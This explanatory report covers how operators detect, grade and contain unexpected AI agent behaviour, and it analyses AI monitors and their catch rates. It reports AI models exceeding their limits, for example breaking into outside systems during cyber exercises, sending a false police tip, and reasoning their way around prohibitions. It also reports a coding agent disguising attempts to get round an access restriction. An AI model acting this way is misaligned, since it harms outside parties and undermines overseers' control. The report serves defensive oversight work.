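# Escalation Paths for AI Agents: Detecting Unexpected Behaviour, Alerting People and Limiting the Damage

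## What an escalation path is

An escalation path is the route from the first sign that an AI agent is behaving unexpectedly to a person with the authority and means to act on it. It includes monitoring for such signs, rules about whom to alert, a way to stop the agent, and the follow-up work of finding out what happened, telling the people affected and deciding whether to restart the agent. Organisations have had similar procedures for computer failures and break-ins for decades. These procedures are harder to apply to agents, which act quickly, without a person approving each step, and with permissions that somebody deliberately gave them.

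An agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it take actions, such as sending email or running code, to pursue a goal. The model by itself only produces output, mostly text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, carries out the actions and returns the results to the model. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the agent and is responsible for what it does. A trajectory is the full record of what the agent read, reasoned, did and received during a run. A monitor examines the agent's activity and flags what looks wrong. It may be a fixed rule, a statistical test or a second AI model that reads the trajectory.

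### One path from first sign to restart

A hypothetical shop uses an agent for customer support. The agent handles 10,000 conversations a day and sends one email in each, or about one every nine seconds. For each conversation, the harness gives the model the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund policy. The model drafts a reply and the harness sends it.

One Tuesday the agent starts promising full refunds on opened goods, which the shop does not offer. The promise appears in about 2% of emails, or 200 a day. Nothing crashes, and the emails go out from the right address, in good English, to customers who had asked a question.

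After six hours, a monitor that checks a sample of sent emails against the refund policy flags one. An alert goes to the engineer on duty, who acknowledges it half an hour later, opens the trajectory and finds the same promise in several others. She has the authority to halt outgoing email, which takes her another fifteen minutes. Customers now have to wait for human staff to answer them. Her team saves the trajectories, searches them for everyone who received the promise, writes to those customers and looks for the cause. After fixing it, they run the agent on old conversations to check whether it still makes the promise, then let it send email again, at first to a small share of customers.

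Most of this depended on decisions made before that Tuesday. Somebody had chosen how many emails the monitor would read, put the engineer's number in the alerting system and given her permission to shut down a service that customers were using.

### The federal definitions

The closest thing to an official vocabulary for such events is in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on 16 October 2026. It contains ten voluntary practices. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, called it the government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. According to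 ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the document uses "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order directs agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence".

The agencies define a control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the scope of a task or ensure human oversight. Those policies may be explicit or implicit, so an action can count even if the operator did not foresee it and forbid it in writing. It can also count without harming any outside party. The agencies' examples go beyond hacking to include unauthorised payments, movements of physical machinery and communication with outside parties.

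The agencies set no threshold for "significant" and list severity scores among the areas for future work. A single wrong refund promise breaches an explicit policy, but few operators would call it a control incident. They would be more likely to do so if there were two hundred a day, each committing the shop to pay money. The operator has to set its own threshold, preferably before the first case arrives.

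A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the support agent had drafted a message to the shop's entire customer list and the harness had refused to send it, that would have been a near-miss. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece in Eurasia Review, argues for keeping records of near-misses because they expose a weakness before it causes harm.

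The agencies sort their ten practices into five stages, which correspond closely to the shop's Tuesday:

- Prepare: limit what the agent can reach, and get people and controls ready.
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity, and check and protect the monitors themselves.
- Respond: preserve evidence, and shut the activity down.
- Recover: verify containment before the agent resumes.
- Report: coordinate with affected parties, notify government and share information publicly.

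Although the practices are listed in order, the agencies want operators to consult all of them throughout an incident. A lawyers' summary in the National Law Review stresses that reporting happens throughout the cycle, not only at the end.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision, rather than for businesses like the shop, but added that the practices "may also apply to deployers". In a statement in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, CISA more narrowly singled out agents before deployment, with reduced safeguards, and other high-risk systems that are not public. A support agent that answers ordinary customers is a borderline case, but most of the practices apply to it without much difficulty.

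### Why prompt injection falls outside, and who objects

In the definition, "uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor any adversarial source directed the agent to take the action. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a customer's message. An agent that obeys them is still following instructions in the agencies' terms. The agencies treat a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way.

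The same refund emails to customers could be classified in three ways, depending on their cause. If the agent misapplied a clear policy without prompting from anyone, this could be a control incident. If a fraudster's message contained hidden text telling the agent to promise refunds, it is an attack on the shop. If someone at the shop pasted last year's policy into the agent's instructions, the operator arguably directed the agent to send the emails.

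The distinction is sound because a system or its information is the target of an ordinary cybersecurity incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. The two can overlap, since an agent may break into somebody else's computers without being told to, but they need different remedies. Responding to an attack means finding the attacker and closing the way in, while responding to an uninstructed action means examining the model, its training and the limits on it. NIST had already divided the field along these lines at a workshop in May 2026, where *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for AI under attack, with prompt injection as an example, and another for harm from misuse or malfunction. The October definition therefore leaves prompt injection to other guidance, which does not imply that it is safe.

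Critics reply that this other guidance is thin and that the people most exposed must wait for it. Ariel Parnes, a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, made this argument in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* By his account, about half of the incidents that the frontier laboratories disclosed between July and October reached outside parties, none of which was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The document has no practices addressed to these bystanders. Parnes also objects that the layers the agencies want monitored (model, harness, host and network) omit identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and access grants through which a deployed agent acts.

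Parnes works for a company that sells services to the audience he calls neglected, and he somewhat overstates the neglect. The agencies do tell laboratories to notify affected parties, keep a channel open for outside reports and revoke credentials after an incident. But he is right that bystanders lack guidance on which of their own logs to keep, which access to withdraw and whom to call. Companies that deploy agents have only slightly better guidance. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* mentions a February 2026 NIST concept paper on identity and authorisation for agents, and quotes David Soto, security chief at Trellix, as saying the government's efforts are "barely starting". It also cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey in which 65% of enterprises reported at least one damaging incident involving an agent.

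The exclusion is also hard to apply in practice, because nobody knows the cause when the alarm goes off. The engineer at the shop sees a refund promise that breaks policy, but she would need to read the trajectory carefully to tell whether it came from an injected instruction or a spontaneous mistake. It makes little sense to run separate paths for control incidents and attacks, because the operator would have to choose between them before investigating. An operator does better to alert and stop in the same way for both, and to classify the incident later, when the cause affects what to repair and whom to notify.

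### The four delays

The five stages describe the order of the work. How far the harm spreads depends mostly on how long the stages take, and it helps to split that time into four delays because different people and tools control each one.

| Delay | Begins | Ends | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| To detection | First harmful action | A monitor or a person raises an alert | 6 hours |
| To acknowledgement | Alert | A person takes responsibility for it | 30 minutes |
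| To containment | Acknowledgement | The harmful actions stop | 15 minutes |
| To notification | Containment, or earlier | Affected people learn what happened | Days, if the shop is slow |

Harmful actions continue from the first one until containment, and that interval is the sum of the first three delays. Total exposure is therefore roughly

exposure ≈ rate of harmful actions × (delay to detection + delay to acknowledgement + delay to containment)

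The shop's agent sends 200 wrong emails a day, or about 8.3 an hour. Over 6.75 hours, that comes to about 56 wrong emails. If every email had been wrong, it would have sent about 2,800 during the same delays.

Cutting detection from six hours to one would reduce the shop's total from 56 emails to about 15, while cutting acknowledgement from thirty minutes to five would prevent only three or four. But if the alert arrives at six on a Friday evening, in an inbox that nobody opens until nine on Monday, acknowledgement takes 63 hours and the total rises to about 577. A better monitor would hardly help. TechRadar's *The new cyber gap is response latency*, by the founder of a risk consultancy, argues that this is the usual failure in cybersecurity. Organisations buy better detectors, then lose time at the handover while people work out what kind of problem they have and who may decide. This is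 one practitioner's opinion, without data, but it is a good reason to measure acknowledgement separately rather than only as part of a general "response time".

The formula is rough because it assumes a steady rate, while a real fault may grow or may occur only when a certain kind of customer writes in. It also counts all actions equally, which fails for an agent that can do something irreversible. Deleting a database even once is a disaster, however quickly people respond. For irreversible actions, the only useful check is one that runs beforehand. Where software stops the agent automatically, the formula no longer includes the acknowledgement delay, because containment doesn't depend on a person responding.

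The formula omits notification because notification affects how much harm each wrong email does, not how many go out. Until the shop sends a correction, 56 customers believe they can return opened goods, and some will post them back. In the incidents of 2026, notification could take a very long time. Parnes, in TechRadar, cites one case in which OpenAI notified the affected party 84 days after the breach.

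### What differs from ordinary incident response

The established procedures were developed for a different kind of event. *We're Still Running 1990 Incident Response in a 2026 World* (Trent, 2026) traces them to the Morris worm, a program that disabled much of the early internet in 1988, and to the response teams and handbooks that followed. The written instructions that security teams inherited from that period assume a human at every step, from reading the alert to restoring the backup. NIST completed the third revision of its own handbook, Special Publication 800-61, in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), and the October practices build on it.

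In May 2026 NIST brought together more than 400 people from government, industry, universities and civil society to ask how well traditional incident response suits AI. Their answers form Internal Report 8621, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced on 2 November. The report, quoted in MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, warns that traditional response life cycles "may fracture or be incomplete" when responders apply them to AI.

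Part of the trouble is that the agent causing the problem is authorised to be there. Responders to a break-in look for an account or program that does not belong, but the shop's agent sends its wrong emails through the same permitted channel as its correct ones. Eurasia Review observes that permission to use a tool is not permission for every use of it, but ordinary access controls check only whether the agent may use the tool at all. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the workshop's participants pointed out that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that works through several connected services. They wanted responders to be able to cut off an agent's permissions and credentials wherever it is running.

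The most obvious difference is speed. In the fifteen minutes the engineer needs to halt outgoing email, even this slow agent with one tool sends about a hundred more emails, two of them wrong. Craig Porter, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned in TechTarget's *It's time to update incident response for the AI era* that an AI system may have made thousands of decisions by the time a team investigates it. Participants at the NIST workshop also feared failures that unfold faster than human responders can react.

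The third difference is that investigators may not be able to reproduce an AI agent's failure. An engineer investigating an ordinary software fault tries to make it happen again and learns the cause by seeing what triggers it. An AI model may give different outputs under similar conditions, so the shop can replay the conversation that went wrong and get a correct email. A correct replay doesn't rule out a fault in the agent. The stored trajectory is therefore the best evidence of what happened, and an operator that kept only the final emails has little evidence to examine. Model providers, cloud companies and other suppliers may also hold technical records that the operator lacks, and the workshop's participants wanted contracts to secure access to them in advance. They also recognised that keeping everything creates a privacy risk, because prompts and outputs contain the private information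 of the people who wrote in.

NIST plans to revise SP 800-61 in response. MeriTalk describes a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, which would naturally include prompt injection, and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B would come closest to covering the shop's refund emails. NIST has set no deadline for either part.

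## Setting an agent's limits and grading departures from them

Until NIST finishes that revision, each operator has to decide for itself which actions count as departures and how serious they are. To do either, it first has to write down what the agent may do. The shop's managers know that their agent "answers customers about their orders", but that description is too general for a monitor to check actions against. The monitor needs a scope statement, a list of limits precise enough that two people reading the same trajectory would agree on whether the agent had kept to them. For example, the shop could replace "Be careful with customer data", which is too vague, with "Quote only from the order in this conversation", which software can check by looking up which order the agent opened.

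### Writing a scope statement

A scope statement for the support agent could look like this:

| Subject | Limit | What the monitor compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Read an order, read the refund policy, send a reply | Name of each tool call |
| Targets | The order and email thread of the current conversation | Order and thread numbers |
| Recipients | The address on the order, with nobody in copy | Address fields |
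| Data | This customer's details only, and never card numbers | Names and numbers in the draft |
| Spending | Refunds within policy, up to the price paid; a person approves any above $200 | Draft, order and policy |
| Volume | One email per conversation, 12,000 a day in total | Running counts |
| Everything else | Take no action and pass the conversation to a person | Any call that fits no line above |

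Ordinary software can check most of these lines by comparing fields. The spending line is harder to check because the agent may promise a refund in free text, so an AI model has to check the draft against the policy. Parnes, writing in TechRadar, also recommends that companies record who owns each agent, what it can access and which model it runs on.

The model, the harness and the monitor all need the agent's limits. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to tell agents their task scope and restrictions, and to limit their access to what the task requires, since agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations". National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies' advice on detection again tells operators to define each agent's boundary. The model, harness and monitor should all get their limits from one document. If a new refund policy reaches the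 model but not the monitor, emails that correctly follow the policy will raise alerts.

A monitor whose instructions describe only the kind of work to expect may miss many dangerous actions. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The model's task in these exercises was to attack a practice machine and retrieve a secret. Anthropic tested three of the incidents against a monitor that it uses to block dangerous actions in its coding product. The monitor would have blocked 66% of the model's actions in one incident and 55% in another, but only 7% in the third. Anthropic suspects that the model's actions in the third incident looked too much like a normal exercise, which the monitor was instructed to allow. With a list of permitted targets, the monitor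 could have distinguished an attack on an outside system from a normal exercise.

The last line of the table covers cases that nobody foresaw, and it has to let the agent stop and hand over to staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) warns organisations that test its models that agents often look for other ways to complete a task when the intended one is impossible. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. The shop's agent will meet customers whose orders don't exist or whose problems the policy doesn't cover. If that happens in 3% of conversations, staff will receive 300 handovers a day, and the shop needs enough people to answer them.

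### Allowlists and blocklists

An allowlist permits only the actions it names. A blocklist permits everything except the actions it names, so its author has to foresee every bad one. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police. Its instructions banned logins, purchases and several other actions but, according to Anthropic, "did not rule out form submissions" (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

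Models can also argue about what a prohibition covers. In simulated tests, Anthropic saw models reason that publishing a package to a public software registry "isn't really 'attacking' the registry". Anthropic also searched the training of Claude Mythos 5 for episodes in which the model recognised a constraint and then talked itself out of following it. In 12.7% of the flagged episodes, the model had found a loophole, such as a shortcut that the rules technically allowed.

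With an allowlist, a forgotten case leads to a refusal. A customer who writes from a new address has to wait for a human, somebody complains, and the shop amends the list. A gap in a blocklist may go unnoticed until the agent acts on it. This is the main reason to prefer allowlists, although they take more upkeep and suit some jobs badly. An agent that explores random web pages can't have a list of every page, and the federal agencies recommend a strict allowlist for network access only "where possible". The operator can still let such an agent visit any page but allow only listed kinds of action, such as reading pages and following links, and that list would have excluded the police form.

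An allowlist needs unambiguous entries. In another of the four incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was in scope, partly because it could reach the company's systems from the exercise network. Customers can share names too, so the shop should identify them by order number. The scope statement also limits content, because a list of recipients can't catch a wrong refund promise sent to the right customer.

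Anthropic measured how well a written allowlist restrains a model that is already misbehaving. It replayed the Mythos 5 incident from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn came in between, and in 40% when three turns did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The replays began in the middle of a long attack, so they are weak evidence about a refund conversation that lasts a few turns. For agents that work for hours, they suggest repeating the limits close to risky actions and relying on permissions to enforce them.

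### Instructions and claims

Anthropic advises its testing partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). Such a claim may be false. In all four incidents, the prompt contained the claim that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

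A model that is told "You do not have internet access" and then reaches a live website can conclude either that the statement is wrong or that the website is simulated. Mythos 5 repeatedly concluded that the website was simulated. An instruction to stay off the internet applies whether or not the connection works, so the model doesn't have to work out which explanation is right. The instruction also gives the monitor a rule to check, which the original statement doesn't because it only describes the agent's access.

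The August post does not directly compare the two wordings, and Anthropic blames the model's biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the prompts. The replays in its September assessment give some indirect support. When Anthropic added indirect evidence that the systems were real, Mythos 5 acknowledged the possibility more often but went ahead about as often as before. When Anthropic added a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued its planned upload by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Operators should therefore give agents true, plain facts about their surroundings and state the limits separately as instructions.

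For the shop, "You have no access to staff mailboxes" becomes "Do not open any mailbox; read only the email thread you are answering". If an administrator later grants the agent mailbox access by accident, it still has an instruction not to use it.

### A four-level severity scale

Once an agent departs from its limits, the operator needs a severity level, a grade that fixes whom to tell and how fast they must respond. Four questions give a provisional grade:

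| Question | Minor | Moderate | Serious | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the operator undo it? | Yes, with one correction | Yes, with a day or so of work | Only in part | No, and the loss is heavy |
| Did it reach anyone outside? | No, or only people the agent was serving | One person it was not serving | Several such people, or a public authority | An outside system that the agent entered or damaged |
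| How many people did it affect? | Fewer than 10 | 10 to 999 | 1,000 or more | Numbers alone are not enough |
| Did it weaken oversight? | No | It left gaps in the records | One check or limit stopped working | The operator can't see or can't stop the agent |

The worst answer sets the grade. An average would let three harmless answers hide a disabled off switch. The fifth question is whether the event is still going on, and if it is, the grade rises one level until the harmful actions stop. The level then determines the response:

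| Level | Who hears of it | Response within | Default action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | The team that runs the agent | 1 working day | Correct the error and search for repeats |
| Moderate | The engineer on duty | 4 hours | Hold actions of the affected kind for a person to approve |
| Serious | The engineer and the service's manager | 1 hour | Halt everything the agent sends or changes |
| Critical | Those two, security, legal and a senior executive | 15 minutes | Stop this agent and similar ones, and withdraw their credentials |

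The default action is what happens unless a responsible person decides otherwise. At the two upper levels, software should take this action immediately where it can, instead of waiting for the deadline. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend a control policy that sets out responses to defined scenarios, with infrastructure to enforce them automatically.

The deadlines have to fit the agent's speed. The support agent sends about 417 emails an hour. If every email were wrong, the error would reach 1,000 customers in 2.4 hours, before the four-hour deadline for a moderate event. Raising the grade of a continuing event cuts that deadline to one hour. An operator with a faster agent would need shorter deadlines or more automatic stops.

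### How published scales compare

Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow*, part of its agent governance toolkit, also has four levels. At P0, the agent has harmed or is harming people or systems, and the operator must respond within an hour. The operator has four hours to respond to P1, a policy bypass that could lead to harm; 24 hours for P2, odd behaviour without confirmed harm; and one week for P3, a configuration fault that affects no user.

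These levels are easy to remember, but P0 has no minimum amount of harm. If the definition is read literally, a wrong refund that costs one customer five dollars is a P0, and the default response to a P0 is to shut the agent down and cut it off from the network. A failed kill switch is only a P1, although an operator that can't stop its agent has little protection against whatever the agent does next. The instructions for P1 also conflict, because Microsoft's workflow diagram prescribes the kill switch while its list of containment actions prescribes disabling the affected rule or tool. The engineer who gets the alert should not have to choose between them.

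The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) tells responders to sort incidents by severity, how far the effects spread, regulatory exposure and the effect on customers or patients. In its sample division of roles, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer does it, and legal staff give advice. Waiting for that advice would be a mistake in a critical event, so in the scale above the lawyers are told of the decision but don't have to approve it. The *AI Security Severity Index (AISSI)*, from the security vendor PointGuard AI, uses a weighted sum of five measures, with 25% of the weight on harm already realised. An event that has done no harm yet can therefore score at most 7.5 out of 10.

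The federal agencies have left severity scores to future work, but they say severity may depend on both the uninstructed actions and their impact. They want operators to score near-misses as well as incidents. Participants in NIST's workshop discussed consistent terms for classifying incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. For now, companies may rate similar incidents differently, for example as "serious" or "moderate", so their incident counts are hard to compare.

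### Three events from the support agent

Suppose the agent quotes a refund of $60 in one email when the customer is due $40. The event is minor because one correction undoes most of the damage, the recipient was already the agent's customer, and oversight is intact. The team still has to search for repeats within a working day, because one reported error may be the first of many.

The search finds the same error in 300 emails. Each error is minor alone, but they share a cause, so the shop should grade them as one event. Together they commit the shop to $6,000 in excess refunds and affect 300 people, which makes the event moderate. Because the agent is still sending these emails, the shop raises the grade to serious and halts outgoing email. Once the email stops, the shop returns the grade to moderate while staff write the corrections.

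The shop can grade by pattern fairly easily because it holds all 300 emails. This is harder when a fault in one model causes a few errors at each of many companies. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, an analysis on *LessWrong*, points out that triggers for cumulative harm and shared failures need information from several AI providers, which requires common definitions and data-sharing agreements.

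In the third event, the agent tries to open the accounts department's mailbox, which is outside its task, and the harness blocks it. Nobody outside receives anything, there is nothing to undo, and the limit worked. The answer to every question is the lowest one, yet few engineers would want to leave this until the next working day.

### Harm done or boundary crossed

Operators disagree about such cases because some grade them by the harm the agent did and others by the boundary it crossed. Anthropic said that the Philadelphia tip and similar incidents had minimal real-world impact. The police, whose spam filter had caught the tip, replied in Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia* that their safeguards "do not diminish the seriousness" of it.

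There are good reasons to grade by harm. Staff have limited time, and customers care more about what happened to them than about which internal rule an agent broke. A boundary may also be badly drawn, making a useful and harmless action look like a serious departure. And an agent can do damage within its permissions. MeriTalk notes that a technically secure system can still cause harm through incorrect outputs.

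The harm is often unknown when somebody has to assign the grade, but the attempted action is already in the log. Harm also depends on luck. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to inspect them. One of the systems still leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a live database. If ordinary businesses had installed the package, the same action could have done far more damage. Another model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, but it carried on in most of Anthropic's replays.

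Some harms are also hard to grade. The *LessWrong* analysis finds that existing scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm, and that there is no practical way yet to adjust a grade for vulnerable people. If the support agent pressed a recently bereaved customer to drop a valid claim, this would count as a minor event affecting one person under the four questions.

The choice matters most for near-misses. If the shop graded only by harm, the blocked mailbox attempt would rank lowest, and the shop might learn of the problem only after somebody loosened the permissions. Grading only by the boundary would rank a blocked attempt as high as a successful one, and engineers would spend nights on events the controls had already handled.

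A workable compromise is to grade a blocked attempt one level below a successful one. Reading the mailbox would have been serious, because the agent can't undo having read private messages and a limit would have failed. The blocked attempt is therefore moderate, and the engineer has four hours to read the trajectory. If she finds that the agent mistyped a thread number, she can lower the grade and record why. If the agent tried another route after the refusal, she should raise the grade to serious, because the refusal did not change what the agent was trying to do.

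This rule could still produce too many alerts. If one conversation in a thousand contained a blocked attempt, the shop would have ten moderate events a day. The shop should group attempts that share a cause and grade each group once, as with the 300 emails.

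## Choosing the signals that call for intervention

The shop can grade an event only after a person or software has noticed it. On the Tuesday of the refund promises, the shop took six hours to notice the problem, and about 50 of the 56 wrong emails went out in that time. Its only means of detection was a monitor that read a sample of sent emails. Other signals could have come sooner, though each would also miss some problems. A few kinds of signal are so rarely wrong that software can stop the agent at once, but most justify only a check by an engineer.

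### Fixed rules and tripwires

The simplest signal is a breach of a fixed rule in the scope statement, such as a reply addressed to somebody who isn't on the order. Comparing fields takes little time or compute, so the harness can do it as a blocking check, which runs before an action and can prevent it. The engineer can also see immediately which limit the agent crossed.

A fixed rule catches only what its author wrote down, and the refund promises would have passed every field comparison. Rules also flag some legitimate actions, such as replying to a customer who has written from a new address. One such breach is weak evidence of a problem, but forty in an hour suggest that the agent or the harness has changed.

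A tripwire is a planted file, credential or address that no agent within its limits would touch. The Vanguard USA reports that NIST, NSA and CISA suggest using tripwires, which they call canaries, to detect agents that have gained access outside their intended bounds. The shop could add an order for an invented customer, with an email address that the shop controls. No real conversation leads to that order. If the agent opens it, the limit confining it to the current order has failed, and it may have been reading real customers' orders too.

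A tripwire works without anyone having to define normal behaviour. It should raise few false alarms once the shop has excluded its backup software and any staff who search the whole database. But it can't detect anything the agent does within its limits, including the refund promises, and an agent that exceeds those limits may never trigger it. The shop should put its tripwires where unauthorised access would do the most damage, such as in the accounts mailbox and the payment records.

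### Departures from a baseline

A baseline describes normal activity, using past records. For the support agent, it might include the number of emails per hour, their usual length and how often they promise a refund. A statistical monitor flags large departures from the baseline, which can reveal a widespread change that nobody thought to forbid.

How soon it does so depends on how common the fault is. Suppose the agent normally promises a full refund in 8% of its emails, and the wrong promises raise that to 10%. In *n* emails the normal count is 0.08*n*, and chance alone makes it vary by a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of √(*n* × 0.08 × 0.92). The wrong promises add 0.02*n*. If the monitor raises an alert at three standard deviations above normal, it will typically do so once

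0.02*n* > 3 × √(0.0736*n*), which means *n* > about 1,660

The shop sends 1,660 emails in about four hours, so this monitor would have detected the fault two hours sooner than the one that read a sample. If only one email in a thousand had contained the wrong promise, the monitor would have needed about 660,000 emails, or 66 days. A baseline is therefore good for detecting common faults but almost useless for rare ones, however serious. The calculation also overstates how well the method works, because refunds rise for ordinary reasons, such as a faulty batch of kettles or the week after Christmas.

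Many organisations have no usable baseline for their agents. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a 2026 survey of security professionals by Abnormal AI, a security vendor. Nearly half called their organisations "not at all effective" at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behaviour, while about two in five rated them very or extremely effective. Around half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76% for people's sign-ins. Respondents most often blamed false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity. These are self-ratings, and Abnormal AI has an interest in the subject, but the split is plausible because some agents do much more repetitive work than others. The shop's agent does nearly the same thing 10,000 times a day, whereas a research agent that chooses its own steps may do something new on every run,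 and an observer can't tell whether a step is odd without knowing the assignment.

Google sells a detector that uses a light statistical check to pick out unusual sessions and a language model to examine them. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, gives the example of an agent that looks up stock. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent repeats the call until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The calls produce no errors and may break no explicit policy, but the pattern is unusual. The user might be taking inventory or copying the catalogue for a competitor, so an unusual pattern alone justifies only examining the session.

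Google Cloud's Agent Anomaly Detection was still in private preview in September 2026, and the claims about its abilities are Google's own. The *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* gives no catch rate, the share of anomalous trajectories that a monitor flags. The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow the agent down but can't block its actions. Google lists an agent as "monitored" once the service has recognised it, but the service doesn't examine the agent's logs until the customer switches the analysis on. Agents that don't meet the technical requirements never appear in the list.

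### An AI monitor that reads the trajectory

An AI monitor can assess whether the agent's text fits the task and recognise a refund promise however it is phrased. It can also assess a series of steps together when each looks harmless on its own. But it costs more to run than a field comparison, and it can misjudge text, including text the agent wrote to mislead it.

The shop's six-hour delay came mostly from how little its monitor read. On average, the wait for a first alert is roughly

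delay ≈ 1 ÷ (harmful actions per hour × share the monitor reads × catch rate)

With 8.3 wrong emails an hour, a monitor that reads 2% of them and misses nothing takes six hours on average to catch one. A monitor that reads every email would take about seven minutes, or fourteen if it missed half the wrong ones. Until the monitor reads everything, the shop gains more by widening the sample than by improving the monitor. The difference is greater for rare faults. A fault that occurs once a day would escape a 2% sample for 50 days on average.

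An operator can reduce the cost of checking everything by having a cheap model screen all activity and send the doubtful cases to a better one. The data company Snowflake built its detector this way, and says it processes about 18,000 trajectories a day from the company's own agents and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. In a trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, the detector flagged three people. One case was a rogue agent that had terminated a process for every user of a shared cloud workspace. The other two were ordinary software development that resembled a search for machines on a network.

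Snowflake also ran the detector on about 6,000 sessions of staff who were attacking systems as an authorised exercise. It found potentially risky activity by every participant, but issued no alerts after accounting for what they had permission to do. Snowflake presents this as proof that context reduces false alarms, which it probably does. But in Anthropic's incidents, agents exceeded their permission during such exercises, and a trial that ended without alerts can't show whether the detector would notice that. The figures also come from a vendor that is about to sell the product, and they don't include a catch rate. An operator that reviews only its alerts won't learn what its monitor missed, so one part of Snowflake's method is worth copying. Three other models independently reviewed every trajectory, including those the detector had passed as harmless, and people examined the cases where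 the models disagreed.

### OpenAI's monitor of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described in unusual detail how it uses an AI monitor to watch the coding agents its staff use. These agents can reach some company systems, read the code and documentation behind its safeguards, and sometimes try to change those safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor is OpenAI's own GPT-5.4 Thinking model. It receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts a team to anything suspicious. People see only the sessions it flags, so most employees do not have colleagues reading their work.

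This is after-the-fact review, which checks a trajectory once the agent has acted. At the shop, a 30-minute delay would let through about four more wrong emails. That delay is tolerable for refund promises but not for irreversible actions. OpenAI says a faster monitor might eventually check actions before they happen.

The system had run for five months and covered tens of millions of trajectories. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored, mainly from custom or local set-ups. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the defences. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, the sustained pursuit of hidden aims. Even if the total was only ten million, moderate alerts came from at most one trajectory in 10,000. Still assuming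 ten million, the unmonitored traffic could amount to 10,000 trajectories, and custom or local set-ups are likely places to find permissions that nobody has reviewed.

In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways round the restriction, disguising some of its actions, before settling on an approach that complied. OpenAI traced this partly to the wording of its own instructions, which had encouraged the behaviour. Revising the prompt made such incidents rarer but did not end them. OpenAI concluded that its models can too readily work around restrictions to finish a task, and said it had found no evidence of motives beyond the task.

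OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and found others that would probably have gone unnoticed. This is good evidence that the monitor catches incidents that staff don't report, but much weaker evidence about how many it misses.

One reason is that IT Brief UK does not give the number of reports. If staff had reported ten incidents, a monitor that misses one in ten would still flag all of them about 35% of the time. With a hundred reports, that chance would be negligible. A larger problem is that staff reports aren't a random sample. Employees report misbehaviour they can see, such as an agent arguing with them or deleting the wrong file, and this is also the easiest kind for a monitor to recognise. Both employees and the monitor might miss an agent that quietly weakened a test. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet measure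 with confidence how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in real use. The latest monitor scored perfectly in a separate exercise where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says the exercise was easier than real work in several respects.

### Models that monitor their own kind

One objection to using GPT-5.4 Thinking to watch agents built on OpenAI's models is that the monitor comes from the same developer as the models operators don't fully trust. If such models ever came to hide their aims, the monitor might hide them too. Even if they hide nothing, related models may make the same mistakes. If the support agent misreads an ambiguous sentence in the refund policy, a monitor built on the same model could misread it the same way and approve the email.

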